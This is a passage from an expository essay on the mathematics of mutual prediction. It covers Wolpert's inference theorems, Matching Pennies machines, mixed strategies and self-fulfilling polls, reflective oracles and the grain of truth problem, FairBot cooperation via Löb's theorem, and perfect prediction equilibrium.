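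It also follows that a universe can contain at most one universal device, one that strongly infers every other device and weakly infers every other target under consideration. Wolpert jokingly calls the two theorems together a "monotheism theorem". This resembles Scriven's conclusion that there can be at most one omniscient god, but Scriven assumed that one god wants to defy the other, while Wolpert assumes only that each god could be answering either question about the other's conclusion.

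Wolpert also says a device has "free will" if the settings of other devices never restrict its own. Two devices with free will therefore can't infer each other. This is a very weak sense of free will, since two cameras that people can adjust separately would have it.

### From physical computers to demon theorems

Wolpert proved an earlier version of the theorem for "physical computers" in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000). Each computer's output contained both an answer and the question it was answering. This led to a different obstacle: two computers can't both be able to consider every yes-or-no question about each other's outputs.

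Suppose Ben's computer can consider 10 yes-or-no questions. It has 20 possible outputs, and there are 2 to the power of 20, or about a million, ways to sort those outputs into "yes" and "no". Anna's computer must be able to consider all of these as questions, which gives it over two million possible outputs. Ben's computer would then need far more than its 10 questions to cover them. This resembles Lewis and Richardson's problem, in which each calculator needs more time than the other uses. The argument doesn't depend on independence or on whether any answer is right.

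Wolpert avoided this obstacle by limiting each computer to questions about the other's answer, and then proved the forerunner of Theorem 1. To draw a conclusion about a single computer, he imagined an exact copy of it elsewhere in the universe and supposed that people could choose the two computers' inputs separately. If the universe has room for such a copy, the two can't predict each other. Wolpert concluded that nobody can build a computer that reliably predicts every system's future before it happens.

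This argument shows only that the computer or its copy must fail. Wolpert later proved that one of two independent copies can infer the other, so we can't assume that both fail just because they are alike. The result about a device's own conclusion avoids this problem because it applies to every device and needs no copy. The 2017 paper presented this result and Theorem 1 together as the two demon theorems, in simpler notation. The blog post *laplaces demon* (2014) describes Wolpert's method as a riff on mathematician Georg Cantor's diagonal argument.

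All three papers stress that the results assume very little. They hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum physics, and for devices that have unlimited speed and can compute things no program can. Chaos, quantum effects and slow computers only make a right answer hard to find, so removing them doesn't help in Wolpert's contradictory cases, where no pair of right answers exists. Because the definitions don't mention time, the results also cover observation and memory. For example, two independent recording devices can't both be infallible about each other's conclusions.

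Wolpert criticises earlier arguments of this kind, by MacKay and Popper, as informal. MacKay claimed that a prediction cannot account for how learning it will affect the person. Wolpert replies that engineers who design adaptive control systems allow for such effects all the time. This is a fair objection to the general claim, but it doesn't show how to predict a contrary agent such as the red and green box.

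Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", and bases his results on the devices being part of the universe they predict. But even a demon outside the universe could not correctly answer "Will you answer no?", because the question is about the demon's own answer rather than the universe.

### Predictors that the theorem allows

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on Ben's device being able to answer a negated question, whether Anna's conclusion is "no". Wolpert calls the requirement to answer several questions "seemingly innocuous" and says that many of the results depend on it. The requirement is reasonable for knowledge, since anyone who knows whether Anna's device will conclude "yes" also knows whether it will conclude "no".

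But a set-up may give each predictor only one question. If each device only answers whether the other's conclusion is "yes", the only possible cell is the one where both copy. They can then be right about each other in every history, even if they are otherwise independent. They don't infer each other in Wolpert's sense, because neither has a setting for the other question. So whether two predictors with fixed questions are consistent depends on their rules, which we have to check with the fixed-point test.

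The theorem also doesn't exclude a predictor of one person's single choice. The four histories with coffee and tea already contain one. Wolpert proves more generally that for any single target, some device infers it. The 2007 paper states this without restriction, but it fails for a target with two values in a universe with only two possible histories. The 2017 version requires the target to have at least three values, which is stricter than necessary and, taken literally, would leave out a choice between one box and two. The 2007 construction covers such a choice as long as there are at least three histories.

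The construction is strange, however. We pick one history in which Ben orders coffee and one in which he orders tea. The device has a separate setting for each and outputs "no" in both. To answer "Will it be coffee?", Anna uses the setting that occurs only in the history where Ben orders tea. The answer "no" must be right, but only because the setting rules out the histories in which it would be wrong.

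Wolpert acknowledges that the definition gives a device credit for a right answer it reaches by accident. This strengthens the impossibility theorems, which hold even when accidental right answers count, but it weakens the existence result, because a device can meet the definition without predicting anything in the ordinary sense. The device in the four-history table is better evidence that a single choice can be predictable, because Ben can order either drink whichever question Anna asks.

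Newcomb's puzzle requires only this one-way inference. The predictor has to be right about the player's choice, but the player doesn't have to be right about the forecast. The theorem becomes relevant only if we also make the player an independent device that infers the predictor's conclusion.

### Answers that are only probably right

Theorems 1 and 3 are about guaranteed answers. In many models of prediction, the predictors give only probabilities, as do the learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which try to predict a universe that contains them. Once we assign probabilities to histories, independence in Wolpert's sense restricts two devices very little, because the contradictory combinations of settings must be possible but can be rare.

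Wolpert gives an example that we can fill in with numbers. Suppose Anna's and Ben's devices are both on setting 1 in 94 percent of cases, and their conclusions then agree. Each of the other three combinations occurs in 2 percent of cases, and the conclusions then differ. When Anna's device is on setting 1, it is right about 98 percent of the time, since it is wrong only if Ben's is on setting 2. When it is on setting 2, it is always right. The same is true of Ben's. We can bring both devices as close to perfect as we like by making the other three combinations rarer.

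This works only because the settings are strongly correlated. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin to choose between the two settings. Exactly one device is right in the half of cases that are then contradictory, and both can be right in the other half. The two devices can therefore give at most 150 right answers per 100 cases, or 75 each if they are equally accurate.

Wolpert proves a corresponding limit on accuracy, measured from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). If the settings are statistically independent and equally likely, the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4. Two devices that are each right 75 percent of the time each score 1/2 on this scale, so they reach the limit. If one device is always right, the other can do no better than guessing.

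## Removing the contradiction with probabilities

Anna and Ben's set-up is still contradictory if we replace "never wrong" with "right 99 percent of the time" for both of them. Exactly one of them is right in each round, so their accuracies always add up to 100 percent, and if Anna is right 99 percent of the time, Ben's accuracy is 1 percent.

Because this result comes from counting rounds, it holds whether the errors come from chance, poor data or a slow computer. The players' accuracies have a similar limit in rock, paper, scissors. If each player picks the move that beats the one they expect, a prediction is right exactly when the player who made it wins. At most one player can win each round, so the two accuracies add up to at most 1.

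Two agents can both be right 99 percent of the time if their rules rarely conflict. Suppose Anna always copies, while Ben opposes in a fraction *r* of the rounds and shows heads in the rest. At most one of them can be right when Ben opposes, and both can be right in the other rounds, so their accuracies add up to at most 2 − *r*. For both to reach 99 percent, Ben can oppose in at most 2 percent of the rounds.

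### The guessing machines

In the 1950s Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger, both at Bell Laboratories, each built a machine to play Matching Pennies. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes Shannon's version. The machine secretly predicted whether a person would move a lever left or right, based on patterns in the person's earlier moves. It scored a point if the prediction was correct, and otherwise the person scored. Satat, in *Mind Reader*, a report on a modern version of the game, notes that two sides choosing truly at random would have equal chances, but that people find this extremely hard to do.

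Hagelbarger called the other machine SEER and described its games against people and other machines in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). When two such machines play each other, every point for one is a point against the other, so they can't both do as well as they do against people. By the usual account, Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's, although it was simpler. In *On Hagelbarger’s and Shannon’s matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and got the same result.

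*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) finds the same conflict between a trading program and a market. The trader wants to hold shares before the price rises and bet against them before it falls. For any deterministic trading program that always returns an exact position, Svozil constructs a computable series of prices on which every position loses money. Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10 percent each period, and the program holds one share in the first period, bets against one share in the second and then stays out. The price can fall to 90 and then rise to 99, so the program loses 10 and then 9.

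Svozil also proves the reverse, that for any computable price program whose price always moves, some trader profits in every period. The two results are compatible because in each, one side's program is fixed first and the other's is then designed to beat it. In a single game, the trader's and the market's programs can't each be designed after the other is finished.

### Choosing at random

Game theorists restore a fixed point by letting each player use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with a fixed probability for each act. Let *x* be the probability that Anna shows tails and *y* the probability that Ben does. Anna does best to show tails if *y* is above one half and heads if it is below. If *y* is exactly one half, both sides are equally good for her. Ben's best replies to *x* are the reverse. The only pair in which each strategy is a best reply to the other is *x* = *y*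 = 1/2. The value 1/2 also solves *a* = 1 − *a*, which has no solution when *a* must stand for a single coin showing heads or tails. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

John von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the method to Holmes and Moriarty in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), sixteen years after Morgenstern first used the example. In their version, Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes at either station. He loses 50 if he waits at the earlier station while Holmes goes on to Dover, because Holmes can then escape abroad. If Holmes gets off early and Moriarty goes on to Dover, the chase continues and the payoff is 0. Holmes's payoffs are Moriarty's with the sign reversed.

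| Moriarty's payoff | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off early |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off early | −50 | 100 |

If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *m*, Holmes has no reason to prefer either station when

100*m* − 50(1 − *m*) = 100(1 − *m*),

which gives *m* = 0.6. The corresponding calculation for Holmes gives a 40 percent chance of going to Dover and a 60 percent chance of getting off early. Moriarty then catches him 48 percent of the time. In Conan Doyle's story Holmes gets off early and Moriarty goes past him, which is the most likely of the four outcomes at these odds, with a probability of 36 percent.

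### What the players give up

With mixed strategies, each player correctly predicts the probabilities of the other's choices, but not which choice the other will make. Anna knows that Ben will show tails with probability one half, but any guess she makes about his coin is right only half the time, so she is no longer a perfect predictor in the original sense.

Holmes can do slightly better than that. His best guess is that Moriarty will go to Dover, and Moriarty's best guess is that Holmes will get off early. Each guess is right 60 percent of the time. These accuracies add up to 120 percent, which is possible because neither man's choice depends on his guess. If Holmes always acted on his guess, he would always get off early, and Moriarty could learn to wait for him at that stop.

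Mixed strategies also need a source of chance that the other player can't predict. Laplace's demon could foresee how a coin would land, so a coin toss would not hide Ben's choice from it. If Anna and Ben could both foresee each other's tosses and still acted on what they foresaw, the original contradiction would return.

Probabilities also remove the contradiction from Svozil's market. If a fair coin decides whether the price rises or falls by 10 percent, every trading program has an expected gain of zero, no matter how much its designer knows about the market.

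A less obvious difficulty is that nothing makes the players choose these exact odds. When Anna plays half and half, Ben does equally well with any odds, including always showing heads. His only reason to play half and half is to stop Anna from exploiting him, and she has no reason to change her odds until he changes his.

Mixed strategies also don't help a set-up that already had too many outcomes. If Anna and Ben both want to match, they already had two equilibria, both choosing heads or both choosing tails. Mixed strategies add a third, in which both toss fair coins and match only half the time.

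### Forecasts that the public hears

Replacing a yes-or-no forecast with a number can also help a single predictor who has to announce the forecast. Publishing an election poll can make it false, because it can draw voters to the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or to the one who is behind (an underdog effect). In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that a pollster who knows how voters will react can still publish a correct forecast, provided that small changes in the published figure cause only small changes in the vote. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made the same point about economic forecasts that year.

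Let *x* be the announced share of the vote and *f*(*x*) the share the candidate then gets, both between 0 and 1. The announcement is right if *f*(*x*) = *x*. An announcement of 0 is either right or too low, and an announcement of 1 is either right or too high. If *f* is continuous, some announcement from 0 to 1 must be right, because the difference *f*(*x*) − *x* can't change from positive to negative without passing through 0.

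Suppose voters favour the underdog, and

*f*(*x*) = 0.7 − 0.4*x*.

If the pollster announces 70 percent, the candidate gets 42 percent, and if the pollster announces 42 percent, the candidate gets 53.2 percent. The correct forecast *x* solves *x* = 0.7 − 0.4*x*, so 1.4*x* = 0.7 and *x* = 0.5, which means that announcing 50 percent produces a vote of 50 percent.

Here the pollster could also find the correct figure by repeated correction on paper. Starting from 70 percent, the successive figures are 42, 53.2, 48.7 and 50.5. Each error is 40 percent of the size of the one before, in the opposite direction. If voters reacted more than one for one near the correct figure, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. The correct figure would still exist, but the pollster would have to solve the equation to find it.

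The theorem shows that a pollster can forecast a share of the vote when voters react at different announced figures. It doesn't make contrary individuals predictable. If each of 1,000 voters switches candidates at a different figure, the result changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and some announcement is within 0.1 points of the result it produces. If 300 of them switched at the same figure, the result would jump by 30 points, and the best available forecast could be 15 points out. If the only voter is contrary, the share is always 0 or 100 percent, and the pollster has the same problem as the demon facing the red and green box.

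### When the response jumps

Suppose a town builds a flood wall only if the announced probability of a flood is one half or more. The town stays dry if it builds the wall and floods if it doesn't. The actual probability of a flood is therefore 1 for announcements below one half and 0 for all others. No announced probability is correct, because the actual probability jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any of the values in between.

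The forecaster could toss a fair coin and announce either 49 or 51 percent. Before the toss, the probability of a flood is 50 percent, so either announcement is off by only one percentage point. But after the announcement, anyone who knows how the town reacts can tell for certain whether the town will flood. The forecast is therefore accurate only about the situation before anyone heard it.

### Reflective oracles

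Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano turned this use of chance into a general method in *Reflective Oracles*. In computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a given type, even if no program could answer them. Each question to a reflective oracle names a machine *M* and a threshold *p*, and asks whether *M*'s probability of returning 1 is above *p*. The machine may itself put questions to the same oracle. The rules are:

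- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle always answers "yes".
- If it is less than *p*, the oracle always answers "no".
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer involves a fresh random draw, even if the question is the same as before.

We can represent the town by a machine that returns 1 for a flood and 0 for no flood. The machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half. It returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability *q*, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

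If 1 − *q* were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, so *q* would be 1 and 1 − *q* would be 0. If 1 − *q* were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, so *q* would be 0 and 1 − *q* would be 1. Both cases contradict themselves, so 1 − *q* must be one half, which means the oracle answers "yes" half the time and the town floods half the time.

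How often the oracle answers "yes" depends on the question. Suppose the volunteers ask whether the probability of a flood is above 30 percent, and start work if the answer is "yes". The probability then has to be exactly 30 percent, so the oracle has to answer "yes" 70 percent of the time.

A machine that does what the oracle indicates, instead of the opposite, has three solutions. It can return 1 always, never or half the time, and the oracle's answers are correct in each case. Many reflective oracles therefore exist, which matters when several agents have to share one.

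### Why a reflective oracle always exists

A list can give the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to each question and the probability that each machine returns 1. In a corrected version of the list, the oracle answers "yes" if the listed probability that the machine the question is about returns 1 is above the question's threshold, and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability, so a list can have more than one corrected version. Each machine's corrected probability is calculated from the oracle's listed probabilities. A reflective oracle is a list that is one of its own corrected versions.

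Without random answers, the correction would jump from "yes" to "no" at the threshold, as it does in the flood example, and there might be no such list. Random answers fill the gap with every value in between. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that rules with their gaps filled this way have a fixed point. For a suitable finite set of questions, *Reflective Oracles* also gives a more elementary proof using an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria provide the answers. The game for the flood machine has three players.

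Programs that use a reflective oracle to pick the act with the better expected result always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, suppose Anna's program queries the oracle on whether Ben will show tails with a probability greater than one half, and shows tails if the answer is "yes". Ben's program queries it on whether Anna will show heads with a probability greater than one half, and also shows tails if the answer is "yes". The only consistent result is that each shows tails half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from the programs themselves.

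### What a reflective oracle cannot do

The oracle can't tell an onlooker whether the town will flood on a particular day. If the onlooker asks the same question as the town, the oracle draws a new random answer, unrelated to the town's.

It also can't reveal an exact probability in every case. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that a machine can find a probability to any precision by asking whether it is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to a range of less than 0.1 percentage points. But if the machine could tell for certain that a probability was exactly one half, the flood machine could be set not to flood in that case as well, and the contradiction would return.

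The oracle also doesn't solve the halting problem. If a machine has some probability of running forever without returning anything, the oracle answers as if that probability were split between 0 and 1, in proportions that can be arbitrary. Its answers therefore don't show whether the machine will stop.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that get closer and closer to the oracle's answer probabilities. The program cannot compute how close any estimate is. An exact reflective oracle can therefore be used to prove that a description is consistent, but it cannot be built.

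### Can agents learn to predict each other?

So far the players have had correct probabilities from the start, but real agents have to learn them. A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses about the other player's strategy, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each learner begins by giving the other's true strategy a positive probability, however small, they come to predict each other in a repeated game and eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this initial probability a "grain of truth".

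The condition is hard to meet. Suppose Anna and Ben each assume that the other always shows heads or always shows tails. In the first round Anna shows heads and Ben shows tails. Ben concludes that Anna always shows heads, so he shows tails again. Anna concludes that Ben always shows tails, so she switches to tails to match him. Ben has now seen her show both sides, which neither of his hypotheses allows.

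We could add "Anna copies my last coin" to Ben's list. But if Ben believed this, he would switch sides in every round, and that strategy isn't on Anna's list. If we added it to hers, her best reply might change to a strategy that isn't on Ben's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circularity as the core of the grain of truth problem. A solution needs a set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that set, so the set has to be a fixed point.

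Small sets of this kind are easy to find. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until a chosen round, or until anyone defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, some strategy in the set is a best reply. Including every possible strategy doesn't work, because there are too many for each to have a positive probability.

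John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many games, no set of strategies can meet several reasonable conditions at once. The players must be able to learn each other's behaviour, and the set must always contain a good reply. It must also stay the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails, and contain a deterministic substitute for every random strategy. In Matching Pennies, these conditions conflict because Anna can beat any deterministic strategy that she can learn.

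### Recent solutions to the grain of truth problem

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about those strategies. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper focused on players who don't know what game they are in and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their 2025 paper supplies the proof.

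Their set consists of all strategies that a program can follow with the help of a particular reflective oracle, including every ordinary computable strategy. It also contains a mixture that gives every strategy in the set some positive weight, and the best reply to that mixture. Players who start with this mixture as their beliefs therefore give some positive probability, or a "grain of truth", to each other's actual strategies. If they know which repeated game they are playing, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about later rounds eventually show each side about half the time.

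Nachbar's result does not apply to this set because the set fails the condition about deterministic stand-ins. It contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate.

Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. A player who maximises expected winnings chooses at random only when two acts are exactly equally good. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never happen, so the players don't choose at random and don't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to create exact ties. This reply defends the theorem but also shows how much it depends on the oracle.

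Players who don't know the game may never learn enough about it. A player who believes that trying something new would be disastrous won't try it, and so won't discover that the belief is false. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which each player occasionally draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches 1.

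The most doubtful assumption is that all the players use the same reflective oracle, which the paper says is hard to justify for people. In the example of the two copiers, one reflective oracle could lead both players to show heads, and another could lead both to show tails. Each oracle is consistent, but if Anna used the first and Ben the second, each would mispredict the other. A shared oracle therefore serves the same purpose as a convention about which outcome to expect. The paper suggests that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

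*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, written by a group mostly at Google, describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. It uses a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about a single predictor rather than about any machine. This predictor is a weighted mixture of all the universes that machines with limited access to the oracle could generate, and some of those universes contain agents that use the same predictor. The paper proves that such an oracle exists and that the predictor becomes accurate in every universe in the mixture.

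This oracle doesn't assign arbitrary results to machines that never finish, but it has two restrictions that reflective oracles don't. All the agents must start with the same prior probabilities, and they can ask only a limited number of questions before each act, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

Because these agents predict themselves, they can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies playing the prisoner's dilemma can each reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate. Treating choices as evidence can also make false beliefs harder to correct. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never do it. Its predictions about what happens may then be accurate while its beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently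 remain wrong.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the older theory to language models in repeated games. It proves that agents that update their beliefs about their opponents and gradually learn to give good replies will approach Nash play without special training. But the proof assumes that the agents have a grain of truth, which the work on oracles tries to construct. It also excludes a class of games whose payoffs are so adversarial that agents can't both learn and give good replies.

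### A learner facing a contrary agent

The same tools show what an ideal learner does when the agent it predicts tries to defy it. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No program can carry it out exactly, so the predictor isn't one of the computable things it predicts. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an ordinary deterministic oracle doesn't solve this problem, because predicting programs that use the oracle takes a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of the things it predicts.

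Kusum proves that this predictor can also learn part of a pattern. If every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, the predictor learns this even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The basic form of Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it. An agent can therefore be predictable in some respects and unpredictable in others.

If a hypothesis in the class takes *K* bits to describe, the probability it assigns to the observed data is at most 2 to the power of *K* times the probability the predictor assigns. This limits how often a contrary agent can succeed. Suppose Ben has access to the same oracle and always shows the side of the coin to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Each time the two probabilities differ, Ben's rule assigns probability 1 to a result that the predictor gave less than one half, so the ratio of the rule's probability for the data to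 the predictor's more than doubles. If Ben's rule takes *K* bits to describe, this can happen fewer than *K* times on average. After that, the predictor always assigns exactly one half to each side, and since neither side is less likely, the oracle's random answers determine which one Ben shows.

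## Consistent mutual prediction without chance

Mixed strategies and reflective oracles make mutual prediction consistent, but the players can no longer predict each other's exact actions. To keep exact predictions, we have to restrict something else. We can let a predictor make no prediction about some opponents, stop one agent from reacting to the other, or change what counts as a good reply.

### Cooperation by proof

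Two programs that predict each other by running each other may never finish. They can avoid this by searching for proofs about each other instead. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

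Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even though both are copiers and mutual defection also seems to fit their rules. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", then it can prove *S* itself. The system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because we might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for every statement.

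The theorem's proof uses a statement *L* that amounts to "if there is a proof of *L*, then *S* is true". Suppose there is a proof of *L*. The system can check that this proof exists and combine that fact with *L* to prove *S*. By our assumption, *S* is then true. So if there is a proof of *L*, then *S* is true. This is *L* itself, so we have proved *L*, and *S* follows.

For Anna's FairBot and Ben's, the argument goes like this:

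1. Anna's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does, and Ben's cooperates if there is a proof that Anna's does. Both facts follow from the code.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. It gives a proof about each program separately.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So arithmetic proves that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that both cooperate.
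5. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

There is no regress because neither program runs the other or waits for it to finish. Each only has to find a finite proof. The FairBot in this argument can search without limit, but LaVictoire and colleagues note that a version with a maximum proof length also cooperates with itself if the maximum is large enough. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, whereas an older program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a version with a few symbols changed.

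Löb's theorem also determines which of the two outcomes occurs, which required a convention or a shared oracle in the earlier set-ups. But the outcome depends on what the programs do when they find a proof. Two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect by the same argument.

### When the opponent does the opposite

FairBot copies its opponent's move, so if the opponent does the opposite of what FairBot does, no pair of moves passes the fixed-point test. Two real programs would still each make a move. Suppose Ben's program defects if it can prove that Anna's FairBot cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. To cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that Ben's program will fail to find that proof.

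FairBot can't do this. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a system that proved that some statement has no proof would prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can do that. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. Ben's program also finds no proof, so it cooperates and succeeds in doing the opposite of FairBot.

If we change what Ben's program does by default, FairBot succeeds instead. Suppose Ben's program cooperates if it can prove that FairBot defects, and otherwise defects. To cooperate, it would have to prove that FairBot's search will fail, which is equally impossible. Both programs therefore defect, so FairBot's act matches that of Ben's program.

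These matches involve no contradiction because a program that finds no proof has made no forecast. In the first match, FairBot found no proof that its opponent would cooperate, even though the opponent did cooperate. If we counted FairBot's failure to find a proof as a forecast of defection, that forecast would be false. Prediction by proof is never wrong if the axioms are sound, but it can't work for every opponent.

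A longer search helps only against an opponent that has a time limit. If Ben's first program has a time limit, FairBot can check that program's whole search, prove that it finds nothing, and cooperate. Ben's program then cooperates too.

LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot, an improved version of FairBot, had to get around the same obstacle. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have 3. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot does defect against that program, because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, but ordinary arithmetic can't prove that the search fails. For this second proof, PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. It can then cooperate with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, while defecting against the program that always cooperates.

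### Letting only one agent react

A simpler repair is to order the agents so that each reacts only to forecasts of those before it. This removes every loop, so exactly one outcome is possible. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs in which the first could react to a forecast of the second, and this repair allows reactions in at most 45 of them.

The order need not be chronological. In Newcomb's problem, the player acts after the predictor has filled the box, but comes first in the order because the predictor reacts to the player.

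Whoever goes first can still make predictions. If Anna goes first, she may know that Ben would show tails if she showed heads, and take this into account. Once she has decided on heads, she also knows that he will show tails. Both can be infallible, provided that Anna doesn't then change her coin in response to his.

Going second is an advantage in a game of pure conflict. In Matching Pennies, for example, the second player always wins. If Moriarty can react to a forecast of Holmes's choice, he catches Holmes and gets 100. If Holmes can react to a forecast of Moriarty's choice, Moriarty can do no better than go to Dover and get 0. When both choose at random with the equilibrium odds, Moriarty gets 40 on average. Each therefore wants the other to go first, and if both insist on reacting, the original contradiction returns.

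In other games, going first is better. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, uses these payoffs, with Anna's first:

| | Ben goes straight | Ben swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Anna swerves | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If Ben predicts Anna's move and responds to it, he swerves when he foresees that she will go straight. Anna knows this, so she goes straight and gets 3, while Ben gets 1. Each driver would therefore prefer the other to do the predicting. If both go straight because each expects the other to foresee it and swerve, they crash.

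The two farmers from the earlier example have the same problem. Suppose each field earns $24 minus $1 for every field that either farmer plants. If each farmer reacts to the other, each plants 8 fields and earns $64. If only the second farmer reacts, the first plants 12 fields and earns $72, and the second plants 6 and earns $36. If both try to be first, each plants 12 and earns nothing.

The better predictor can therefore end up worse off, like the player in Newcomb's problem who simulates the predictor. Putting the agents in order doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whoever goes second gains by defecting, whatever they foresee, so the other agent defects too. An author who repairs a set-up this way has to specify who goes first and explain why the other agent accepts that order.

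### Outcomes that survive being foreseen

Both agents could keep reacting if we changed what counts as a best reply. In the standard theory, an act is a best reply if no other act would give the agent a better outcome, assuming everyone else's acts stayed the same. Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed dropping that assumption, because if an agent had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen that too.

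*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, which Dupuy wrote with Ghislain Fourny and Stéphane Reiche, applies this idea to games in which players take turns. The players assume that everyone foresees the outcome. They discard any outcome that some player, on foreseeing it, would act to prevent. The earlier example with Peter and Mary is a game of trust with these payoffs:

| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
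|---|---|---|
| Peter ends the game | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts Mary and she cheats him | −1 | 2 |

The usual method, backward induction, starts from the last choice. If Peter trusted Mary, she would cheat because she would get 2 instead of 1. Peter would then lose 1, so he ends the game and both get 0.

With perfect prediction, the players first discard the outcome in which Mary cheats, because Peter would foresee it and end the game. That leaves Peter with 0 if he ends the game and 1 if he trusts Mary, so he trusts her. Mary then cooperates, because no other outcome is left for her, and both get 1.

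The gap can be larger in a longer game. Suppose Peter and Mary take turns to end the game or pass, with these payoffs:

| When the game ends | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mary stops at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peter stops at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary stops at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

In backward induction, Mary would stop at move 4, so Peter would stop at move 3, so Mary would stop at move 2, so Peter stops at move 1 and gets 1, while Mary gets 0. Under perfect prediction, nobody can foresee Mary stopping at move 2, because Peter would respond by stopping at move 1 to get 1 instead of 0. All the later outcomes give Peter more than 1, so he passes at move 1, and Mary has to pass at move 2. Nobody can foresee her stopping at move 4 either, because Peter would respond by stopping at move 3. He passes at move 3, and the game ends with 5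 for Peter and 3 for Mary.

Backward induction relies on what rational players would do at move 4, yet its conclusion is that rational players never get past move 1. If Mary reached move 2, she would have evidence that Peter doesn't reason as the argument assumes. The perfect prediction method avoids this problem because it assumes rational play only at the moves the players reach.

The paper proves that a finite game has exactly one perfect prediction equilibrium if the players can see all earlier moves, nothing depends on chance, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes. This equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for every player.

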